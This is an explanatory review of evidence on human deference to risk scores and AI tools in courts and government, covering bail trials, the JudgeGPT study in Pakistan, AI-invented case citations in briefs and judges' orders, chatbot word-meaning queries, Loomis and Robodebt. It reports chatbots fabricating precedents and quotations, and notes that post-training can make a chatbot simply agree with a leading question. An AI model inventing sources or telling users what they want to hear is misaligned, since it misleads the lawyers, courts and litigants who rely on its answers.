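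Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. One is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, which they can observe. The other is setting cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, which they cannot observe directly. But the number of these unnecessary cash bails follows from a subtraction:

unnecessary cash bails = people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond − people who received one and caused no trouble

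The researchers can count the second group of people but not the first. But because cases were assigned at random, the first group should be about the same size whether or not the judge saw the score, so it cancels out when they compare the two sets of cases.

Suppose each set has 1,000 people, of whom 700 would cause no trouble on a signature bond. The judge gives signature bonds to 560 of those 700 without the score and 550 with it, so 140 people get cash bail unnecessarily in the first set and 150 in the second. If only 650 people in each set would cause no trouble, those numbers would be 90 and 100. The difference is ten either way, so the researchers can tell whether the score helped without knowing the judge's total number of mistakes.

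In the trial, seeing the score made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate. The researchers never let the tool decide by itself, but they could calculate a range for how well it would have done. For missed court dates and new violent crime, following every recommendation would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge made, mainly because the tool would have required cash from more people who did not need that condition. In the version of the paper published in *PNAS*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report that replacing the judge with an LLM would also have produced worse decisions.

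The judge therefore seems to have been right to overrule the tool often. This depends partly on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake, since someone who cared much more about preventing crime than about avoiding unnecessary bail might prefer the harsher tool.

### One judge and half the cases

Only one judge took part in the trial, and that judge may have been unusually independent. Wisconsin's supreme court had also warned in *State v. Loomis* (2016) against letting a risk score determine a sentence, which may have made judges there more cautious than judges elsewhere.

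*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that the design of the trial could have changed how the judge responded. People like to decide similar cases in the same way. A judge who gets scores in only half of the cases might ignore them to treat everyone consistently, or might notice patterns in the scores and apply them to the other cases. Either response would shrink the measured difference between cases with and without scores. A court that showed the score in every case might see a larger effect.

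Raji and Liu also model two other ways a judge may respond to the tool. A judge who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings may pay less attention as the warnings multiply, and a judge who sees the tool make mistakes may stop trusting it. In both models, what happens in one case affects the next, but the analysis of the trial assumes no such effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this assumption more credible by using only first arrests, but the judge could still form habits across cases. A larger trial could test for such habits by showing the score to some judges in every case, to others in half of their cases and to others in none.

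### Virginia, where the influence faded

Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and the scores influenced them less over time. The tool's influence should have grown if judges had come to defer to it automatically as they got used to it.

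Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. One reason is that judges were lenient toward young people, who are more likely to reoffend. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less blameworthy, and the score does not measure blame. Their leniency would look like a mistake if sentences were meant only to prevent crime, but an official who also considers blame can have a good reason to reject an accurate prediction.

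Some departures were harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that defendants who were employed or married tended to receive more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while black defendants tended to receive longer ones.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations to keep people out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as the people they released with the same score. If the judges had noticed real signs of danger that the score missed, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

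### Which overrides help

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined whether bail judges make more accurate decisions when they override an algorithm. They relied on the court's more or less random assignment of cases to judges, which made it unlikely that differences between judges came from differences in their cases.

In the 2023 working paper, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but the study covered only 62 judges, so this group was about six people.

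The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a very good predictor of misconduct before trial.

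A court could use results like these to advise individual judges on when to trust the tool. It would first need to measure each judge's record over many cases. The successful group had six people, and some of them may have been lucky.

### How accurate the scores are

The case for following a score also depends on how accurate the tool is. Researchers often report accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve). Here, the AUC is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen person who would miss court a higher score than a randomly chosen person who would not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial instruments. These tools are clearly better than guessing, but they would often give the higher score to the wrong person.

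More sophisticated algorithms may do better. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail records and compared it with judges. The judges released people with a 75% predicted risk of failure, which mostly meant missing court, at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures.

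These gains depend on judges following the algorithm's recommendations. Judges in Dane County and Virginia often rejected the advice, so a court that bought a better algorithm might see little of the benefit. The judge was also not entirely to blame for the Dane County result, because the tool would have done worse alone.

### Weaker evidence from other courts and the laboratory

Most courts that adopted risk scores did so without a randomised trial. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. The studies reported lower incarceration after courts introduced the tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 50% of defendants had gone to jail before, about 39% would afterwards. The studies also reported less reoffending, with an odds ratio of 0.85.

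These effects are substantial, but the tools may not have caused them. A court that adopts a score as part of a campaign to jail fewer people would probably jail fewer people even without the score. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall evidence as weak. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles in another review and found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but they found few high-quality studies.

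Laboratory experiments, usually with members of the public, have also found modest effects. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions about reoffending in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This includes cases where they already agreed with the algorithm, so it understates how often they changed their minds when they disagreed. Green and Chen (2019) found that advice made participants more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected their predictions about high-risk black and white defendants differently.

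Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest overreliance by judges. This is a fair reading of the evidence on risk scores in American criminal courts, but that evidence comes from a few tools and a single randomised trial with one judge.

### A chatbot for judges in Pakistan

LLMs can explain a statute, summarise a file and draft a judgment, so they may influence a judge's reasoning as well as the result. In the largest trial so far, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 district courts in Pakistan to three groups. The judges were all volunteers and made up about half of the country's trial judges.

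The researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asked a question, software searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gave the ten most relevant passages to the model. The answer cited these passages in footnotes, which the judge could open and check. One group received the chatbot with training on how to use it and verify its answers. A second received the chatbot with a general course on technology and law, and a third received only the course.

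| Group | Judges | Additional logins per judge | Additional prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| Chatbot and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | comparison group | comparison group |

Access alone therefore led to little use. In a later survey, 55% of the judges in the comparison group described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, so comparisons between the groups may understate the effect of such tools relative to having no AI.

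### Whether JudgeGPT sped up the courts

Mehmood and colleagues report that courts closed 6.3% more cases in districts with median exposure to the chatbot, where about 20% of judges had received it with targeted training. That is 1,848 more cases a year, compared with an average of about 29,200 per district.

This estimate is less reliable than a comparison of the three groups would be. Pakistan publishes case totals by district, not by judge, and the latest figures covered 2024, before the comparison group started its course in February 2025. The researchers therefore compared districts that had more judges in the first wave of training, in March and April 2024, with districts that had fewer. Chance affected which judges were in the first wave, but a district's share also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered. Districts with many judges keen on new technology might have been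 speeding up for other reasons.

The researchers found no significant relationship between exposure and the districts' earlier characteristics, and differences in earlier trends were small, which is reassuring. But 2024 was an unusual year, in which Pakistan's courts closed about 5.0 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023. The analysis accounts for the average national increase, but not for every reason why closures rose more in some districts than in others.

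The size of the effect is also surprising. If 20% of a district's judges raised its output by 6.3%, and their colleagues worked as before, those judges must have closed about 32% more cases on average. Judges in the trial reported deciding an average of 115 cases a month, so this would be about 36 extra cases a month. But from March to August 2024, when almost all the accounts belonged to the first wave, each account averaged only about ten conversations with JudgeGPT a month. A smaller effect would be easier to believe, although a judge could reuse one good template in many cases, and the training might have improved working habits in general. Case totals for 2025, which would include later waves, should help to settle whether the effect is this large.

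### Whether the decisions changed

The researchers checked in several ways whether the quality of decisions fell as their number rose. In districts with more exposure, appeals fell by less than 1% of the average of 19 per 1,000 closed cases. This fall could easily be due to chance, and it was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes.

Appeals are a limited check on accuracy. A litigant who loses because of a false statement in a judgment may not notice it, or may lack the money to appeal. The researchers do not yet know how many decisions higher courts will reverse, because appeals in Pakistan often take years.

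They also compared judgments the same judges wrote before and after the trial began. An LLM rated the later judgment as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and targeted training, and in 42% for the comparison group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their choices matched the LLM's about 71% of the time, almost as often as they matched each other's (73%). But the judges had submitted the judgments themselves, the analysis covered only 259 judges, and a more cautious statistical test could not rule out that the chatbot made no difference.

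Mehmood and colleagues did not report whether the chatbot changed who won. They had an LLM score judgments for language biased against women or in favour of Muslims, and found no clear effect. A judge can use neutral language and still decide for the wrong party, so these scores are weak evidence about outcomes. Researchers could test for an effect on outcomes by comparing how often landlords, employers or prosecutors won before judges with and without access to the chatbot. That would reveal a general shift toward one side, but not errors that favoured each side equally often.

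### What judges asked the chatbot to do

JudgeGPT's logs are the trial's most direct evidence about deference. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided what to say and wanted help with the text. In roughly another fifth, they handed over part of the judging by asking the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance.

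A judge who asks for an answer does not necessarily adopt it. The judge might request a draft order and rewrite it, or ask who should win to test a conclusion already reached. The researchers did not measure how often judges accepted a wrong answer.

Targeted training led judges to use the chatbot relatively more for improving text and summarising documents, and less for open legal questions, where LLMs are more likely to hallucinate and judges find it harder to check the answer. Trained judges were also more likely to decide first and then have the chatbot carry out the decision.

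However, these are changes in shares, and judges with targeted training sent more than eight times as many prompts. The total number of risky requests would fall only if their share dropped to less than an eighth of its previous level. Training may therefore have made the average use safer while exposing judges to more wrong answers overall.

### Checking debt cases in Los Angeles

Deferring to an AI system may be less worrying if the existing process already involves little checking. In American debt collection cases, a court can issue a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles respond, so usually nobody disputes the creditor's paperwork. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

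*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. It found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of them because of serious defects, such as a debt too old to enforce. In 10% the court should have awarded less money, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, so the 4% could amount to more than a thousand wrongful judgments a year.

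The researchers built an assistant that uses LLMs to check each requirement and links its recommendation to the relevant passage or table in the court file. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest for requirements that required a lot of searching, where the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%.

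The task suits this kind of help because whether a file contains a signed declaration is a factual question, and a reviewer can check the assistant's answer by reading the relevant page. The standard for accuracy was less certain than this suggests, because the researchers treated the majority view of three law students as the right answer, and the students did not always agree. The researchers also gave participants more time and resources than court staff have. An attorney with four minutes might gain more from the assistant, or might rely on it without opening the files.

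In an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), described by Worledge and colleagues, 206 law students worked with legal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. Software that highlighted important passages cut the time they needed by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. AI-written summaries did not improve their speed or the quality of their work. This may be because a careful reader has to check a summary against the original, whereas highlighting directs attention to the original. In another experiment, with 59 law students, access to GPT-4 made legal drafting much faster but changed its quality little or not at all.

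### Whether an LLM reasons as a judge should

Deciding an appeal is harder to grade than finding a missing document, because good judges may disagree. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 American federal judges who had taken part in an earlier experiment involving a fictional appeal in a war crimes case. Researchers had varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent should matter to the legal question, but sympathy normally should not.

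Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent had no clear effect. GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy, which was also how law students had responded in the same experiment. Posner and Saran changed GPT-4o's instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, with little success.

Someone who thinks judges should apply the law as written might conclude that GPT-4o did better than the human judges, while someone who thinks they should temper the law with a sense of justice might conclude the opposite. The experiment cannot show which view is right, and agreement with human judges is a poor test of quality if those judges were wrong. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the case, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of precedent. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and newer ones may reason differently.

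An LLM that follows precedent closely could be a useful check on a judge swayed by sympathy, but it would be a poor guide in the rare case where mercy is legally relevant.

### Whether people would accept AI judgements

Courts also depend on losing parties accepting the result. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings led by either a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the proceedings led by a human as fairer when everything else was the same.

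The gap shrank when the AI proceeding included a hearing and produced a decision that people could understand. It was related more to whether participants expected the judge to be accurate and consider the whole case than to whether they expected it to have empathy. This suggests that people resist AI courts partly because of how they expect them to work, and that better procedures could reduce that resistance.

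Participants in such experiments read about a dispute in which they have no stake. Someone who has just lost custody of a child in a ruling by an AI system might react very differently. Most courts are considering tools that assist a judge, and people may object less to a judge who used a chatbot to find precedents than to one who let it write the reasons for the decision.

Perceived fairness is separate from accuracy. A hearing before an AI judge could make people feel heard even if nothing they said could change the result. That would increase the court's epistemic power without giving anyone better reason to believe its decisions.

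## Court cases involving AI-generated claims

Court files can show how a single false claim spread. An LLM invents a precedent, a lawyer copies it into a brief, and a judge may repeat it in a ruling. Each step leaves a dated document, and a judge can question the lawyer under oath about what happened between steps. Invented precedents are also good evidence of uncritical deference. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a minute, so a lawyer who cites one that does not exist almost certainly did not check.

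Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they cite, so judges rarely expect a brief to contain an invented case. A case invented by a chatbot therefore gains credibility when a lawyer signs the brief that cites it. Even a judge who distrusts AI systems could accept it, because the judge may not know its source.

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Lawyers suing the airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. When the court and Avianca's lawyers questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the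 cases instead of correcting the error.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

*Flycatcher*, a trademark dispute in the same court, has an unusually detailed record of how false citations got into a brief. Steven Feldman represented one of the defendants, Affable Avenue. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, found that he had misused AI in three filings:

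| Filing | Problem | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brief asking the court to dismiss the claims, June 2025 | 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, and the brief attributed false quotations to real ones | Another defendant's lawyer |
| Response to the judge's demand for an explanation, July 2025 | A quotation attributed to *Mata* came from a law firm's article about it | The court, using a Google search |
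| Proposed reply brief, August 2025 | It cited a case that did not exist | Another defendant's lawyer |

Joel MacMull, the lawyer who reported the errors, was also asking the court to dismiss the claims, so he had no obvious interest in discrediting a brief on his own side. Two days after Feldman filed the brief, MacMull emailed him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw it. Feldman said he would correct the brief and then falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull himself wrote to the judge.

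At a hearing in August, Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with some AI features, and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He said he had not had time to visit a law library, where he could have used the main commercial databases, and admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections.

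If true, Feldman's account would have been a clear example of automation bias, since he would have accepted a program's changes without looking at them. Failla did not believe him. She found that an AI system had generated the false citations and that Feldman had never verified them. She also pointed out that, even by his own account, he had filed citations to cases he had not read.

The August error would have been especially easy to catch. Feldman was replying to an argument based on a real case, *Himmelstein*, but he misnamed the case and gave a citation that led to an unrelated criminal appeal. The correct citation was in the part of the opposing brief he was answering, and he had used it himself in an earlier letter.

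Failla wrote that she objected to Feldman's knowing use of unreliable methods, his refusal to verify the results and his evasive answers, not to lawyers using AI. After considering lesser penalties, she entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its defence. She also allowed MacMull to apply for legal fees from Feldman. The misconduct she described was Feldman's, but American law generally holds clients to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says that the client's remedy would presumably be to sue him for malpractice.

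The case is strong evidence that a lawyer can keep relying on an AI system after explicit warnings. It is not evidence that chatbots can mislead judges, because MacMull reported the invented cases to Failla six days after the brief was filed. The damage was the time everyone spent on the invented cases, and the penalty.

### What the number of cases shows

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases when he updated it on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI tools. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison had counted 116 cases from 12 countries in the database (*AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025). Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that invented citations were the most common problem, followed by errors such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Most entries did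 not identify the AI system. The systems identified included ChatGPT, Claude, specialised legal research products and the proofreading tool Grammarly.

These figures do not measure how often AI systems mislead lawyers. A case normally enters the database only if a court finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material, although Charlotin also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database omits false citations that nobody noticed, that a judge ignored, or that lawyers quietly corrected. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it knew of such incidents anecdotally but did not systematically track them nationally.

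The number of briefs with invented cases that courts identify can rise while the number filed falls. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 such briefs in one year, and courts identify 100 of them. The next year lawyers file only 500, but opposing lawyers have learned to check for invented cases, and courts identify 200. We could not calculate an error rate even from a complete count without also knowing how many filings used AI and contained no false citations.

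People without lawyers account for most of the American cases, according to an analysis of the database by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, which Willison quoted in October 2025. Greater carelessness is only one possible explanation. They may use chatbots more often than lawyers do because they cannot afford legal help, and opposing lawyers may be more likely to check their citations. They may also lack access to the commercial databases that lawyers use, which would make their errors harder to detect.

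The recorded cases probably also overrepresent crude errors, because these are easier to catch. An opponent who cannot find a cited case knows that something is wrong. If the case exists but the brief misstates what it decided, the opponent has to read it to notice the error, and the two sides may then disagree about what it means.

### Errors in judges' own orders

A trial judge in Georgia relied on two cases that do not exist when refusing to reopen a divorce. Nimat Shahid had asked the court to reopen it, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before notifying her by published notice. On appeal, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote in *Shahid v. Esaam* that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both cases in her response to Shahid's request and appeared to have prepared the judge's order.

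Judges in many American courts ask one side's lawyer to draft an order for them to sign. This saves time, but a false citation can then pass from a brief to a ruling without the judge having to write it or look it up.

Shahid pointed out the invented cases when she appealed. Lynch did not respond, and 11 of the 15 citations in her brief were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases supported a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees. The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum allowed. It suspected that she had used AI but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order.

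Appeal courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law, and there was no transcript of the hearing that could be used to show otherwise. Shahid overcame that presumption by showing that the cases in the order did not exist. If she had not looked them up, the appeal court would probably have upheld the order. The appeal did not establish that the invented cases changed the judge's decision, since the judge might have refused her request without them.

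In two federal courts, the errors came from the judges' own staff. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* confirms that both judges acknowledged this in letters in October 2025.

In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers reported several errors in his opinion, which Senator Grassley (2025) listed in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made. It also quoted passages that did not appear in the cited decisions and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. Neals explained that a law student interning for him had used ChatGPT for research without authorisation. He withdrew the opinion. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* (2025)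 reports that the corrected version again allowed the lawsuit to continue.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes. The news site MeriTalk reported that his order misquoted the law, named parties who were not in the case and cited declarations by four people unconnected to it. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. The state attorney general's office asked for a correction two days later. Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary Chairman Wants Answers* reports that Wingate replaced the order the next day, removed the original from the public record and gave the new version the original date. These changes would have made the errors harder for outsiders to notice.

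In both courts, the parties' lawyers noticed the errors only after the judge had issued the order. Some errors were easier to spot because they concerned the case itself. A company knows what it has said, and a state's lawyers know the text of the law they are defending. A subtler mistake about an old precedent could have gone unnoticed for longer.

Neals reached the same result twice, but this is weak evidence about whether the false material influenced him. He may have had enough good reasons without it, or he may have anchored on the conclusion he had already published. A second judge who had never read the first opinion could have provided a better test.

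### Asking chatbots what a word means

Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia used chatbots openly and for a different purpose. James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, had installed a trampoline at ground level by digging a pit, building retaining walls and adding a wooden surround. When a girl fell and hurt her face, her father sued him. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only injuries arising from "landscaping".

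Judge Branch (2024), in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" meant. Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not install recreational equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. Judge Newsom agreed, but he wrote a separate opinion about how he had tried to interpret the word before it became clear that the court did not need to.

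Courts generally give an undefined word its ordinary meaning. Newsom consulted several dictionaries, but they did not settle whether landscaping has to involve plants or improve the appearance of the land. Photographs of the trampoline made him doubt that it counted as landscaping, though he could not explain why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and its definition included paths, fences and water features. When asked directly, it replied that installing an in-ground trampoline could be part of landscaping. Google's Bard replied that this depended on the definition and that there was no right or wrong answer.

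Newsom's main argument is that ordinary meaning depends on how people normally talk, and LLMs learn from an enormous amount of everyday language. He cites an estimate that one OpenAI model was trained on 400 to 500 billion words. LLMs also use context to distinguish between senses of a word, such as a baseball bat and the animal. On this view, a model's answer predicts how people use a word, which is what the judge wants to know.

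Newsom also compares LLMs with the alternatives. Judges choose between dictionary definitions and seldom explain their choice. Surveys of the public are impractical in most cases, and critics of studies that search large collections of text say researchers have too much discretion in choosing the texts. A chatbot costs little or nothing to use, and a judge can publish the questions and answers, as Newsom did in an appendix. He proposes that judges use the answers alongside dictionaries and never simply apply them to a case.

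One objection is that a model's answer can depend on the wording of the question. "Is sinking a trampoline into the lawn to improve the look of a garden landscaping?" and "Is assembling sports equipment in a concrete-walled pit landscaping?" could describe the same job, but they invite different answers. Newsom accepts that models are sensitive to wording, and he came to think he should have asked only about the word's general meaning. He recommends trying several questions and models and reporting all the results.

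Newsom replies that lawyers and judges can also shop around for a convenient dictionary. They can, but the number of dictionaries is limited, while a lawyer can rephrase a question hundreds of times and disclose only the most favourable answer. Disclosure does help, because an opponent can respond by asking the model other questions. Repeating the original test may be harder, because companies change and withdraw their models. Bard, for example, had already been replaced when Newsom published his opinion.

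Another objection is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models were trained on. Newsom admits he is unsure, and he worries that people with less access to the internet may be underrepresented. In parts of the American South, for example, a "toboggan" is a knitted hat, but when he asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, it mentioned only the sled. Two Alabama neighbours in a dispute could both have meant the hat. Dictionaries have gaps too, but the one Newsom consulted listed the hat and labelled it as a regional use.

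A chatbot's answers also depend on post-training, which developers use to make models more helpful and agreeable. An answer may therefore reflect what users like to read as well as how people use a word. ChatGPT agreed when asked the question about the trampoline, which was worded in a way that invited agreement.

The most serious objection seems to be that the method can look like a measurement without being one. Newsom suggests asking a model the same question many times and recording how often it gives each answer. If a model answers in 95 of 100 attempts that the trampoline counts as landscaping, the figure shows only how consistently that model answers that question, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 95% of people would agree. If 60% of people would answer yes, a model that always gives the most likely answer would answer yes every time. Asking several models helps less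 than it seems to, since they may have been trained on much of the same text.

Researchers could test whether the method works by surveying people about a few hundred disputed words and comparing their responses with the models' answers. This would not require a new survey for every lawsuit, so it would avoid Newsom's practical objection. Until models pass such a test, their answers are more useful for suggesting meanings a judge has overlooked than for showing which meaning is most common.

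Newsom also noticed that ChatGPT's definition matched his own sense of how people use the word, and he worried that he might accept it for that reason, which is the risk of selective adherence. Because he disclosed the question he asked, lawyers and other judges can criticise it, and this makes the risk easier to guard against. The parties in New Jersey and Mississippi had no such opportunity until they found the errors.

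### A secret formula at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court considered whether a sentence is unfair when the defendant knows that the judge used a tool but cannot examine it. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

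Before sentencing Loomis, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument. It rated him high risk on all three scales: pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when explaining the sentence of six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, in three ways. He had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not test the scores because the company treated the formula as a trade secret. He also had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS predicts behaviour from data about groups. Finally, he objected that the tool took his sex into account.

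The court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records on which the scores were based. It accepted that data about groups could inform a sentence if the judge also considered the individual. It found that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing.

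The first part of this reasoning is the weakest. If a defendant's form lists three previous arrests when he has only one, he can correct it. But without knowing how the formula weighs arrests, he cannot tell whether the mistake added one point to his score or five. He also cannot argue that the formula gives arrests too much weight. Defendants in Britain's Post Office prosecutions had similar difficulty challenging computer records.

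The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They cannot use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Judges also have to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. In addition, the court required reports that contain COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

- the company has kept secret how the tool weighs different factors and calculates its scores;
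- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

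These warnings give judges reasons to doubt a risk score, but no estimate of how wrong it might be. A judge who reads that a tool may overstate the risk for minority defendants still does not know whether to adjust a particular score slightly or ignore it. The court did not test whether the warnings would change the sentences judges impose, and some judges might come to treat them as routine text.

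The requirement for independent reasons is also hard to enforce. After Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. That may be correct, but a judge who has already seen a score cannot easily know how the case would have looked without it. If he has anchored on the score, he may give more weight to an old conviction and then sincerely cite it as an independent reason. An appeal court sees only the stated reasons, but a randomised trial like the one in Dane County could show whether the scores influence sentences.

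## Government decisions and reports that relied on automated claims

Loomis at least knew which scores the judge had seen, and a court heard his appeal. People who receive an automated debt notice are often in a weaker position, because the notice presents a calculation as fact and they have to disprove it. Public inquiries have examined two such cases in detail.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government tried to recover welfare payments from people it thought had under-reported their earnings, under a scheme known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

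Australian law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but employers only had to tell the tax office each person's total pay for the financial year. The scheme's software divided that total evenly between the fortnights. If the resulting income was too high for the benefit a person had received, and they did not supply evidence against it, the government demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and has no income. She claims Newstart, the unemployment benefit, for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. YourLifeChoices' *Newstart Allowance payment rates from 20 September 2017* (2017) gives the full rate for a single person as $538.80 a fortnight. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. If the software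 averages her earnings over the whole year, it calculates:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | 13 × $1,500 | $19,500 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $19,500 / 26 | $750 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | 0.50 × $150 + 0.60 × $496 | $372.60 |
| Supposed overpayment | 13 × $372.60 | $4,843.80 |
| Debt with a 10% penalty | 1.10 × $4,843.80 | $5,328.18 |

She owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight when she received the benefit. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, was in a similar position. She had worked full time for six months and then claimed a student payment, but the software spread her wages over the whole year.

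Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few recipients did. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the commission and described the results in Austaxpolicy. He found that only about 5% of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. For people on youth payments, the figure was below 3%.

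For years before Robodebt, officials had compared tax and benefit records and used a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, the government treated the mismatch itself as evidence of a debt. By late 2016 it was sending out 20,000 notices a week, some about payments from five years earlier, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed that their annual income total was correct without being warned that the software would average it.

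Only about 40% of people had responded in the 2015 pilots, so officials could have predicted that many of the debts would result from people not responding. By January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Warnings about Robodebt

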